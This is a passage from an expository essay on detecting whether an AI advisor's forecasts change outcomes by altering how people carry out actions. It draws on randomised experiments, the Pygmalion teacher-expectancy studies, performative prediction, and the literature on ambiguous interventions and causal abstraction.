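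Randomising only the forecast would detect any effect it has, including its intended effect on the decision. To isolate a leak, the experimenter also has to keep the forecast from changing the action. The company could commit to launching a batch of products and then draw lots to decide whether each team reads a forecast of 10 percent or 60 percent. Teams discouraged by low forecasts would succeed six times as often after reading the higher one. If the teams ignored forecasts, the two groups' success rates would differ only by chance.

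The experimenter should randomise the whole message, because an AI advisor's warnings and suggestions may matter more than its number. The choice of numbers also matters, since forecasts of 10 and 40 percent would not show any effect on a team that becomes careful only at 50 percent. If a grim forecast leads anyone to cancel a launch, the company has to count that launch in the group that saw the grim forecast instead of dropping it.

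Comparing average outcomes can also miss a forecast's influence. Suppose half the teams are discouraged by low forecasts and half grow complacent after high ones. A forecast of 60 percent gives success rates of 60 percent in the first half and 10 percent in the second, while a forecast of 10 percent gives 10 percent in the first half and 60 percent in the second. In the experiment, the average success rate is 35 percent under either forecast, although the choice of forecast changes every team's chance of success by 50 percentage points. *Actions Have Consequences* avoids this problem by assuming that predictions have the same effect across all cases, and argues that the assumption is reasonable for several classes of problem. Where it isn't, the experimenter has to compare outcomes separately for each kind of team.

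### Why it isn't enough to compare similar choices

The test can give the wrong answer if, instead of fixing the action, it compares past cases in which people saw different forecasts and chose the same action. This can happen even if the forecasts were random, because the chosen action may be a collider.

Suppose 200 patients might benefit from an operation. Half are robust and half are frail. The surgeon can see which are which, but this isn't in the records. The operation succeeds for 90 percent of robust patients and 50 percent of frail ones, regardless of the forecast. A random half of each group gets an encouraging forecast, and the rest get a discouraging one. The surgeon operates on every patient with an encouraging forecast, but only on the robust patients with a discouraging one.

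Now suppose a discouraging forecast also leads the surgeon to hand the operation to a junior colleague, which lowers every patient's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The table shows how many operations succeed in each situation with this leak.

| | Encouraging forecast | Discouraging forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No leak, surgeon chooses the patients | 70 of 100 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| No leak, every patient has the operation | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
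| Leak, surgeon chooses the patients | 70 of 100 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Leak, every patient has the operation | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

When the surgeon chooses which patients to operate on, the records show a 20-point leak in the case where there is none, and no leak in the case where there is one. Operating on every patient gives the right answer in both cases.

No hospital would operate on frail patients just to test its forecasts, but it can let the surgeon decide whether to operate before anyone has seen a forecast, and then randomise what the surgical team reads. The surgeon still picks the patients, but the forecast doesn't affect that choice, so the two groups contain the same mix of robust and frail patients. The result applies only to patients whom surgeons would choose without a forecast, and the test misses any influence that depends on reading the forecast before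 deciding.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose that launches succeed 35 percent of the time after one forecast and 45 percent after another. With the success rates from the launch example, that is what would happen if the second forecast raised the chance of care from 50 to 70 percent. The usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

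where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here the square is 7.84, the bracket is 0.475 and the denominator is 0.01, so the company needs about 370 launches in each group.

A hospital, a lender or an employment office might handle 740 cases in a few months, but few companies launch that many products, and a central bank will never make that many decisions. For rare decisions, the drawing may be the only test available. Small leaks take even more cases to find. Detecting a difference between 35 and 40 percent takes about 1,470 cases in each group.

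Observing how teams carry out the action often requires less data. If the company can see whether each team took care, it needs only about 90 launches in each group to detect a difference between 50 percent and 70 percent of teams taking care. The leak is that change in care multiplied by the difference care makes to the outcome. This method finds only the leaks somebody thought to look for. If a team responded to the forecast by changing the launch date, measuring care would miss it.

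A result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a leak. If each group had 370 launches and a rate of exactly 35 percent, the data would still be compatible with a leak of about seven percentage points in either direction. Whether that is small enough depends on how close the competing actions are.

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. That assumption fails when people talk to each other, and fails badly when the forecast takes effect through the behaviour of a crowd. Telling one driver about a jam barely affects the traffic, but telling every driver might clear the road. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that, in general, when people affect one another, changing one person's prediction isn't the same as deploying a new model for everyone. An experimenter who suspects this kind of influence has to randomise whole towns or hospitals, and then the number of towns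 matters more than the number of drivers.

### Teachers who were told which pupils would bloom

Psychologists have run experiments much like this in schools since the 1960s. The forecast is about a pupil's progress. The action is a year in a particular classroom, which is nominally the same for every pupil, but the teacher can treat each one differently.

*Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) describes the most famous case, the Pygmalion study, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. They gave an ordinary IQ test to the children at an elementary school and told the teachers it was the new "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition", which could identify children about to show dramatic intellectual growth. They gave the teachers the names of these "bloomers", who were in fact a random 20 percent of the pupils. Eight months later, the bloomers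 had gained nearly 4 points more in total IQ than the other children, and 7 points more in reasoning IQ.

Critics objected to the measurements because very young children's scores on a written group test depend a lot on whether they feel like trying, and because the teachers gave the final test themselves and could have coached the children they expected to do well. Another experiment tested this objection. The children who were supposed to excel scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than the others when the testers knew who they were, but only 0.19 higher when the testers didn't. (One standard deviation is 15 points on a typical IQ scale.) This is a kind of leak, but it affects the measurement of the outcome instead of the outcome itself, so anyone testing an advisor should keep the forecasts from whoever judges the results.

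Raudenbush pooled 18 experiments and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points. Individual results ranged from −0.13 to 0.55. This spread isn't surprising, because by the usual approximation an experiment would need about 1,300 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. One of the 18 is also a poor test for a leak, because the researchers had the favoured group taught at a higher level, which changed the action along with the forecast.

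The average conceals a striking pattern. The effect depended on how long the teachers had known the children before they heard the forecast.

| Weeks of contact before the forecast | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

Raudenbush's explanation is that teachers who already knew the children didn't believe the forecast. In one experiment where teachers received the forecasts late, 61 percent later reported that the test information hadn't led them to expect any improvement. The pattern comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them could explain part of it. Researchers who reached the teachers early also tended to work harder to convince them. One falsified the children's past grades and teacher ratings as well as their IQ scores.

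Coaching doesn't seem to account for the whole effect. Among experiments with at most two weeks of prior contact, the average effect was 0.34 when the testers knew the forecasts and still 0.21 when they didn't.

*The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a later chapter reviewing the dispute, reports that the effect in the original study depended on a few bizarre outliers and on scores outside the range of the test. Critics put the effect on IQ at zero, while advocates put it at a correlation never consistently much above 0.2, or about 0.4 standard deviations. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) recounts that Rosenthal's own attempt to repeat the result at another school found no effect. Only slightly over a third of replications found one.

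The evidence is better for outcomes other than IQ. One earlier review that Raudenbush cites put the average effect on school achievement at 0.38 standard deviations, against 0.16 for IQ. *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), a review of 35 years of research, concludes that the effects are real but typically small, and that they may fade over time more often than they build up, though they may be powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups. The 2005 review also suggests that teachers' expectations predict results mainly because the expectations are accurate, so a simple correlation between forecast and outcome is weak evidence that the forecast influenced the outcome.

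The effect can also go in the opposite direction. In an experiment with children in an institution, which Raudenbush left out of the pooled results, the children with high forecasts lost ground. The counsellors had reportedly spent more time with the children who seemed to need it more.

The finding about prior contact complicates tests of an AI advisor. Random forecasts are often false, and people who know the case well may not believe them. The experiment then finds no leak, even though the same people might respond strongly to a forecast they found plausible. It helps to ask participants whether they believed the forecast, and to keep the random forecasts close to what the advisor would have said. The school results also suggest that leaks are most likely where people act on cases they have only just met, like a teacher in the first week of term.

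### Learning from forecasts already on file

Sometimes nobody can randomise. Random credit scores, for example, would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that lending regulations rule this out. Their paper asks when ordinary records are enough. They want to learn

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for a case with features x if somebody sets the prediction to ŷ. This is the total effect of the prediction, including any effect it has by changing the action.

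Most models are deterministic, so two people with the same features always get the same prediction. Suppose the outcome is αx + βŷ and the model always predicts ŷ = 2x. The recorded outcome is then (α + 2β)x. If that equals 3x, the prediction might have a strong effect (α = 1, β = 1) or none (α = 3, β = 0), and no amount of data can distinguish the two. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a deterministic model made the predictions and nothing is known about the form of the effects, the effects of the predictions can't be determined from the records.

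School warning systems show how such records can mislead. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, notes that the predictions of a good dropout warning system should both match actual outcomes and help prevent dropouts. Students with a high predicted risk would then drop out more often than others, even though the high prediction made them less likely to drop out.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records are enough. In the simplest, the predictions contain some randomness, perhaps because the organisation adds noise to protect people's privacy. An analyst can then compare people who have the same features but received different predictions. The conclusions apply only to predictions that such people had some chance of receiving.

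Another is that the model is more complicated than the features' direct effect on the outcome. If the model in the example had predicted ŷ = 2x + x², the outcome would be (α + 2β)x + βx², and β could be estimated from the curve in the data. But this works only because the example assumes that the direct effect of x is linear. If that effect could also curve, the curve in the data could come from either x or the prediction. The general result likewise requires the effects of the features and the prediction to be additive.

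In the last situation, the predictions come in categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk". People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical but get different labels, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the label. Without the assumption that effects add up, the result holds only near the cutoff.

To test these conditions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took American census data on income and added a simulated effect of the predictions, so that they knew the right answer. With a deterministic linear model and 200,000 cases, an analyst who included the old predictions as an input did worse at forecasting outcomes under a new model than one who ignored them. After the researchers added even a little noise, made the model more complicated or rounded its predictions, including them closed the gap. The researchers designed the simulated data to satisfy the method's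 assumptions, so the experiment shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but they may not hold in real records.

All this concerns the forecast's total effect, but a leak is only the part that remains when the action is fixed. Adding the chosen action to the analysis doesn't isolate that part, because the surgeon's choice of patients would still distort the comparison. The cutoff method can isolate it when the action is the same on both sides of the cutoff. For example, a hospital might give every patient in some group the same operation but show staff a red flag whenever the predicted risk exceeds 70 percent. If patients at 71 percent do worse than patients at 69 percent, and nothing else changes at 70, the flag is affecting how staff carry out the operation.

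Even this works only if the hospital kept the predictions, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note are rarely included in standard datasets. An organisation that wants to check later for influence its list of actions didn't block should record what the advisor reported, who saw it and when, the action taken, and as much as possible about how people carried it out.

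## Deciding whether a listed action has one definite effect

An experiment with random forecasts can take hundreds of cases, so it may be quicker to ask whether the listed action has one definite effect on the outcome, however people carry it out. If it does, a forecast can't influence the outcome by changing how people carry out the action. Philosophers and epidemiologists have argued about this question since the early 2000s, mostly without forecasts in mind. They wanted to know what a phrase like "the effect of high cholesterol" means when people can change their cholesterol in several ways.

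### Total cholesterol and its two parts

Theories of causal inference usually assume that when somebody sets a variable from outside, the effect doesn't depend on how they set it. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, question this assumption with a hypothetical example. Researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, so they recommend low-cholesterol diets. But total cholesterol includes both LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. The diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so trials of the diets give conflicting results.

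The table shows their invented population. The shares follow from their assumptions that 20 percent of people have high HDL, 40 percent have high LDL, and the two are unrelated.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

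A doctor can change total cholesterol only by changing HDL, LDL or both. To set it to medium, the doctor has to produce one of the two middle rows, and the patient's risk will be either 10 or 80 percent. The average risk in this population is 48 percent, so the same instruction could help a typical patient a lot or do serious harm. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation because the variable can be set in several ways with different effects, and the instruction doesn't specify which to use. Only "medium" is ambiguous here, because low and high total cholesterol can each come about in just one way.

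Ordinary data do not reveal the problem. In this population, 61 percent of people with medium cholesterol get heart disease, because nearly three-quarters of them have the harmful combination. If doctors ran a randomised trial and used each combination for half of the patients they set to medium, they would find a risk of 45 percent. Both figures are accurate, but a patient cannot use either to predict what will happen if a doctor sets their cholesterol to medium. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in such a trial would reveal that the result depended on how the doctors set the cholesterol level.

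"Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations" considers several answers to the question "What is the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium?" One could report the heart disease risk for each of the two combinations of HDL and LDL that give a medium total, assign probabilities to the combinations and average the risks, or admit that one can't tell. Giving a single risk with no warning would be misleading.

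### When a causal search has to answer "can't tell"

Spirtes and Scheines were mainly interested in algorithms that search data for causes. These algorithms look at which variables are related and which become unrelated when others are held fixed. They also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are unrelated only when the causal graph requires it, not because several effects happen to cancel.

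Suppose HDL also causes Disease 1, and LDL also causes Disease 2. Disease 1 affects 20 percent of people with low HDL and 90 percent of people with high HDL. Researchers record Disease 1, Disease 2, heart disease and total cholesterol, but they have never heard of HDL or LDL. In their data, Disease 1 and Disease 2 are each related to total cholesterol but not to each other.

A search that ignores ambiguity rules out total cholesterol as a cause of Disease 1, because that would make Disease 1 related to Disease 2 through total cholesterol, and the two diseases are unrelated. The result is a prediction that setting total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. This is wrong, because raising total cholesterol from low to high requires raising HDL, and the risk of Disease 1 then rises from 20 to 90 percent.

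If the search allows for ambiguous manipulations, it returns "can't tell" instead. With four recorded variables, there are twelve questions about whether setting one variable would affect another. A search that assumes no ambiguity returns "no effect" for six of them and "can't tell" for the other six. A search that allows for ambiguity returns only two definite answers, that Disease 1 does not affect Disease 2 and that Disease 2 does not affect Disease 1.

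An action can be well defined for one outcome and badly defined for another, as Dong (2022) emphasises in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the risks of heart disease to 10 percent for low total cholesterol, 30 percent for medium and 80 percent for high, however the total is made up. "Medium" still covers two combinations, but both now carry the same risk. The search can then predict the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease from the records, even if it allows for the manipulation being ambiguous. It still can't predict the effect on Disease 1, which depends on HDL alone.

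The search can distinguish the two examples because Disease 1 is a clue to HDL. In the first example, among people with medium cholesterol, heart disease affects 36 percent of those who have Disease 1 and 77 percent of those who don't. In the second, it affects 30 percent of both groups. So researchers who haven't measured HDL can still find evidence that the combination matters, as long as they have recorded something related to HDL.

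This requires a change to the faithfulness assumption. In the second example, Disease 1 and heart disease are unrelated at medium cholesterol only because two risks happen to be equal, which faithfulness would normally forbid. Spirtes and Scheines make an exception for such cases. They also found examples where reinterpreting the results of existing algorithms wasn't enough. In all of these, the algorithm could detect the problem from the data and return "can't tell", but Spirtes and Scheines had no general rule for when this would be possible.

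### The dispute over body mass index

Epidemiologists had a similar argument about obesity. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticise studies that estimate obesity's effect on mortality by comparing people with different body mass indexes (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). These comparisons don't specify how an obese person would reach a lower index. Diet, exercise and surgery might affect mortality differently even if each brought the same person to the same index.

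Hernán and Taubman object that such studies violate a condition called consistency. Suppose a man with an index of 20 lived to 80. Consistency requires that he would also have lived to 80 if somebody had set his index to 20. If different ways of setting it would have given him different lifespans, "his lifespan at an index of 20" has no single value. Epidemiologists call these fine actions "versions of the treatment." An analyst who wants one answer must either specify the version or show that the versions don't matter. On Dong's account of the condition, all versions must give roughly the same probabilities for the outcome.

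*Paper 1*, a set of reading notes on Hernán and Taubman's article, describes two ways to justify a single estimate. The analyst can assume that every way of changing the index has the same effect, but this is unlikely to be true. Or the analyst can imagine a complicated, and probably infeasible, intervention that gives obese people the mix of diets, habits and other causes of weight that non-obese people have.

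Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, argue that the demand for well-defined interventions is too strict. Replacing "obesity" with "an hour of strenuous exercise a day" doesn't meet that demand, because running, cycling and boxing may affect mortality differently. "Running" in turn covers sprinting and middle-distance running, and "sprinting" covers 100 metres and 200 metres. If researchers always had to settle the narrower question first, they could never start. Sometimes the version of the intervention hardly matters. Drugs lower blood pressure through different mechanisms, but Vandenbroucke and colleagues say that patients generally benefit whichever drug lowers it.

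VanderWeele (2018) defines a hypothetical intervention as well defined if the value somebody sets, the state of the rest of the world and the laws of nature together determine the outcome or its probabilities. Ambiguity comes from leaving out details that affect the outcome, so researchers can stop adding details once the remaining ones don't affect it. For example, they can ignore the difference between 100 and 200 metres if it doesn't affect mortality. But to know which details they can ignore, they need to know something about the effects of different versions of the intervention, and Vandenbroucke and colleagues had complained that researchers often don't know this in advance.

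Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, objects more fundamentally that obesity has an effect of its own, whatever people do to change it. To define this effect, Pearl imagines nature changing a person's obesity and nothing else, then letting the body respond. Any effect a diet has other than through obesity is a side effect of the diet. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, temperature or amount of air, yet drivers can sensibly discuss how tyre pressure affects the ride. Similarly, governments can ban cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know whether smoking causes cancer, because the answer helps them predict the results of many policies.

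This is a good defence of research on obesity, but it doesn't help someone whose list of actions includes "lose weight". That person can't change their weight and nothing else, so they need to know what will happen if they diet or have surgery. Pearl agrees that the risk of death generally depends on the method, and notes that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", gives a range of values instead of one.

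Pearl's defence does not work for total cholesterol either. Dong distinguishes methods that have side effects from variables that lump together parts with different effects. Even an ideal intervention on total cholesterol has to change HDL or LDL, and someone who changes the total while holding LDL fixed is just changing HDL. Researchers can fix the problem by replacing total cholesterol with its two parts, whereas for weight loss they may need to name the method. But a forecast can influence the outcome through either kind of action, because it can affect a choice between diet and surgery as easily as a choice between raising HDL and raising LDL.

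An experiment can help determine whether an action's effect depends on how it is carried out. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, a 2023 review, quotes a suggestion by Yanovski and colleagues to randomly assign people to several treatments that cause weight loss through different mechanisms. If health improves by similar amounts across the treatments, the weight loss itself may be responsible. If it doesn't, "lose weight" is too coarse a description for forecasting health.

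### How much detail a decision maker can leave out

Nobody can describe an action completely. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, point out that people who change their diet also walk down different supermarket aisles, use different pans and fill their kitchens with different smells. They can expect a successful diet to reduce their risk of heart disease without first checking that these other changes don't matter.

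Johnston and colleagues ask when this kind of shortcut is justified. They assume that people have already done everything the decision maker might do, in every circumstance the decision maker might face, and that the data include what happened. They call this assumption precedent. The data don't have to show who did what. Precedent is weaker than the assumption, which they reject, that a decision maker's results will follow the same pattern as the recorded results. A novelist deciding whether to write a romance, for example, would learn more from the sales of their own earlier books than from strangers' sales. Precedent would fail if the novelist wrote obvious science fiction but rigged the text so that a bookseller's algorithm classified it as romance.

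In their main example, the records show people's body mass index, whether they later died, and whether they saw a dietician, a sports coach, a general practitioner, a surgeon or nobody. They don't show how people managed their weight. Write X for the index, Y for death, Z for the type of practitioner and e for the unrecorded method and circumstances. Then

P(Y | X, Z) = Σ_e P(Y | X, e) × P(e | X, Z).

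This has the same form as the earlier mixture formula, with the practitioner in place of the forecast. People who see surgeons presumably use different methods from people who see dieticians. If the method affected mortality, people with the same index would usually die at different rates depending on whom they saw. So if the death rates are the same, the method probably doesn't affect mortality once the index is known.

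Johnston and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the method mattered, the death rates could match only if the mixes of methods balanced exactly. The probabilities would then have to satisfy a polynomial equation, which almost no set of probabilities does. Johnston and colleagues assume that such coincidences don't occur, arguing that separate causal mechanisms are rarely tuned to one another. Given this assumption and precedent, matching death rates imply that mortality responds to the index in the same way whatever the decision maker does. The decision maker can then treat their own efforts to lose weight as interventions on the index.

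In the launch example, suppose one regional office launches carefully 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time. The first office's launches succeed 50 percent of the time and the second's 20 percent, so the company can see that something about the launches matters, even if nobody recorded how careful they were. But if both offices are careful half the time, both succeed 35 percent of the time, and comparing them doesn't reveal the difference between careful and careless launches.

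Johnston and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that results could also match if surgeons' patients happened to be just healthy enough to hide a disadvantage of surgery. Real data can only show that groups are approximately the same, but the theorem requires an exact match. A hidden factor might also be unrelated to which practitioner people see, and comparing practitioners would then reveal nothing about it. Johnston and colleagues suggest checking the method against experimental data but don't do so themselves.

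Forecasts make it harder to assume that an action has precedent, because they can change how people carry it out. If an AI advisor's comments lead a team to launch in a way nobody has tried, the company's records don't cover that kind of launch. The records are more useful if the forecast only changes how often people use methods they have used before.

### Which real actions count as the listed one

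People can't check a forecast for "launch" until they agree on what counts as a launch. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses an imagined conversation to show that this is harder than it seems. Sofia claims that A causes B and predicts what Omar will see if he sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. Omar tries again, leaving A alone, and gets the result she predicted.

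This result is not evidence for the model, although Sofia takes it as confirmation. If Omar must make B equal 5 without changing the distribution of A, the predicted result follows whether A causes B or B causes A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a natural general rule has the same problem. Under this rule, an action is an intervention if it changes the intended variables in the stated way, leaves the other variables' responses to their causes unchanged, and creates no new dependencies. An action meets these conditions exactly when the model's prediction comes true, so no action can prove the model wrong.

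They then prove that the following four requirements, each of which sounds reasonable, together lead back to this circular rule:

- An action that has the same results as an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
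- An action that creates new dependencies between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

Anyone who wants a testable model has to give up at least one of these. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with their own version of the cholesterol example. Each person's heart disease score is, on average, twice their LDL minus their HDL, with both measured as differences from the population average. A researcher who knows only total cholesterol finds that each extra unit goes with an extra half point on the heart disease score, and builds a causal model from this.

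Raising everyone's LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by one unit. The model predicts that the average heart disease score will then rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2. Raising HDL by one unit instead would lower the score by 1. If each part rises by half a unit, the score rises by 0.5, as predicted. Under the circular rule, only this even split counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, so the LDL result doesn't count against the model. One alternative rule drops the first requirement and also counts the rise in LDL as an intervention. Under that rule, the experiment refutes the model, and the researcher doesn't need to know that LDL exists. However, this stricter rule can also reject a model that could have accounted for every result with more complicated interventions.

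A company could make the same mistake as Sofia. Suppose its advisor forecasts a 60 percent chance of success for "launch". A careless launch then fails, and everyone agrees that it "wasn't a proper launch". If they say this after every failure, no result can count against the forecast. The company should decide in advance which launches count, and include careless ones if the decision maker can't prevent them. A hospital faces the same question with cataract surgery. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the surgery can take place at different times and locations, with different doctors and equipment.

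### Checking an action before asking for a forecast

To check whether a listed action has one definite effect, a decision maker can start by writing down the different ways it could be carried out. The people who will carry it out can help, because they know which choices it leaves to them. The list can omit differences that no one has reason to think affect the outcome.

The next step is to ask which versions differ in their effect on the outcome. Knowing the mechanisms may be enough, as it is for HDL and LDL. Otherwise, the decision maker can look for trials of several versions, or compare groups that probably used different ones. Small differences may not matter, because the largest difference between versions limits the size of the leak. Dong points out that coarse variables are often easier to measure and apply to more situations, so some variation can be worth accepting.

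Sometimes it's enough to narrow the circumstances instead of the action. Dong gives the example of biodiversity. Diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two habitats with equal diversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently. "Increase diversity" may still have a fairly definite effect among ecosystems where species interact in similar ways.

If some versions differ in effect, the decision maker has to ask what determines which one people use. Past data can be a good guide when a supply contract determines which cholesterol drug a hospital gives, but a bad one when a doctor chooses the drug after reading the forecast.

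To see why, return to the first cholesterol example and suppose the hospital has one drug that produces the protective combination and another that produces the harmful one. Both bring patients to medium total cholesterol. If a share h of patients get the protective drug, the risk of heart disease is

0.8 − 0.7h.

In the past, 27 percent of patients got the protective drug, so 61 percent of all patients developed heart disease. As long as a contract keeps the mix of drugs the same, 61 percent is the correct forecast for "set total cholesterol to medium", even though it is not the rate for either drug.

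Now suppose doctors see the forecast and choose the protective drug with a probability equal to the announced risk. If the advisor announces 61 percent, doctors give the protective drug to 61 percent of patients, and the risk falls to 37 percent. The only correct forecast is 47 percent, which appears nowhere in the records. Even a million more records from before the forecasts began would only make the estimate of 61 percent more precise.

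The drugs themselves haven't changed, so if the hospital recorded which one each patient received, it could list them as separate actions and learn the risk of each from the same records.

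## Checking when a coarse action can stand for the detailed ones

Listing two drugs separately is easy, but a product launch can involve hundreds of small choices. The list can leave out any choice that doesn't affect the outcome, and we can check which choices those are using the theory of causal abstraction. A causal abstraction is a coarse causal model that predicts the same effects of interventions as a detailed one. If "launch" passes a strict enough version of the check, a forecast can't affect the outcome by changing how the team launches.

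### Two routes to the same answer

There are two ways to predict in coarse terms what an intervention will do. An analyst can carry out the intervention in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or summarise the intervention first and let the coarse model predict the result. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, require both routes to give the same probabilities for every intervention the modeller allows. Write i for a detailed intervention, τ for the rule that summarises detailed states and ω for the rule that summarises detailed interventions. The condition is

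τ(P_do(i)) = Q_do(ω(i)),

where P gives the detailed model's probabilities after the intervention and Q gives the coarse model's.

Suppose a company sells kettles and toasters in two regions, and lists the action "spend $10,000 on advertising" without saying how to split the money between television and the internet. Each $1,000 of television advertising sells 3 extra units of each product in the north and 1 of each in the south. Each $1,000 of online advertising sells 1 extra kettle in the north and 3 in the south, but 1 extra toaster in each region.

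| Television / online | Extra kettles (north + south) | Extra toasters (north + south) |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 / $0 | 30 + 10 = 40 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| $5,000 / $5,000 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| $0 / $10,000 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

For kettles, a coarse model with the rule "4 extra sales per $1,000" passes, because both routes give 40 extra sales however the company splits the money. For toasters, no coarse rule can pass, because the same total produces 40, 30 or 20 extra sales depending on the split.

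Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of the kettle result. In a linear model with n inputs and m outputs, the average input can stand for the separate inputs if a unit of any input adds the same amount, a, to the sum of the outputs. The average output then rises by an/m for each unit of the average input. (The paper prints a/m, which leaves out a factor of n.)

They also require the summary to preserve the order in which people can build up an intervention. Suppose a company spends $1,000 on television adverts unless somebody cancels them, and a varying amount online. Cancelling the online adverts sets total spending to $1,000, and cancelling the television adverts as well sets it to zero. In the detailed model, the second cancellation builds on the first. In the coarse model, setting the total to zero contradicts setting it to $1,000, so a company that acts in stages couldn't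 use that model to plan its next stage.

### Which interventions the check has to cover

Whether a coarse model passes depends on the allowed interventions. Setting only the television budget, for example, doesn't fix the total, because the online budget can still vary. Rubenstein and colleagues' result for cases like the kettle holds because they allow only interventions that set all the inputs or all the outputs at once.

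Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this leaves the modeller too much freedom. If the modeller allows no interventions and each model has only one possible background state, two unrelated models can each count as a summary of the other.

Average probabilities can also hide differences that matter. Suppose half the company's products suit older buyers and half suit younger ones. A television launch succeeds 90 percent of the time for products that suit older buyers and 10 percent of the time for the rest, while an online launch does the reverse. Across all the products, each channel succeeds half the time, so a coarse model that gives "launch" a 50 percent chance of success meets Rubenstein and colleagues' condition. But 90 percent of launches succeed if the advisor's message leads the team to match the channel to the product, and only 10 percent succeed if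 it leads the team to mismatch them. The message can therefore change the success rate by 80 points even though the coarse model passes the check.

Beckers and Halpern fix this by requiring the condition to hold for every probability distribution over the background states. "Launch" fails this requirement because a company could sell only products for older buyers, and then television launches would succeed far more often than online ones.

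Beckers and Halpern's other main change is to let the summary of states determine which coarse intervention, if any, a detailed one corresponds to. Without this rule, two models can each pass as a summary of the other even though X₁ causes X₂ in the first and the two variables are unrelated in the second. This happens if the first model allows only interventions that set X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, because the results then always match. Under the rule, a detailed intervention counts as "spend $10,000" only if it fixes the total at $10,000 and fixes nothing else in the coarse model.

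A strong abstraction, in their terms, also requires that somebody could carry out every intervention in the coarse model. This can fail when two coarse variables overlap. In a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half can differ by at most 2,500, because the halves share a quarter of the grid. Nobody can therefore set the two numbers independently. A list of actions has the same problem if it treats "cut costs" and "cut staff" as independent choices.

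In a constructive abstraction, the strictest kind, each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where everyone in a group responds to advertisements in the same way. A model of the three groups' vote totals can predict the effect of running an advertisement, but it has no action that corresponds to setting one voter's vote. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from some technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't, so a test that requires separate groups may reject a coarse model that works.

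### From approximate abstraction to a limit on the leak

Few coarse models pass this check exactly. Engineers rely on the ideal gas law, for example, even though it is only approximately true of real gases. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure a coarse model's error. In their basic definition, this is the largest distance between the two routes' predictions across all allowed interventions and background states. A coarse model with an error of at most α is an α-approximate abstraction. A coarse model that predicts 30 extra toaster sales from $10,000 of advertising is off by at most 10 sales.

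For models with probabilities, they average the distance over the background states but still take the worst case over interventions. The worst case is what matters for forecasts, because it limits the leak without assuming anything about how people respond.

Suppose that the fine actions within a coarse action a have nearly the same effect, so that the chances of the outcome Y under any two of them differ by at most ε (epsilon). Call the lowest of these chances "low" and the highest "high". By the mixture formula, the chance of the outcome after a forecast F is a weighted average of the chances under the fine actions. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it or higher than the highest, so for every forecast

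low ≤ P(Y | a, F) ≤ high.

The chances after two different forecasts both lie in this interval, which is at most ε wide, so the leak through execution is at most ε.

The earlier bound, D × T, depends on how much the forecast changes what people do, which is hard to estimate and can change, as it did when the caseworkers in Graz became suspicious. The ε guarantee holds even if a new forecast makes every team switch from one way of launching to another.

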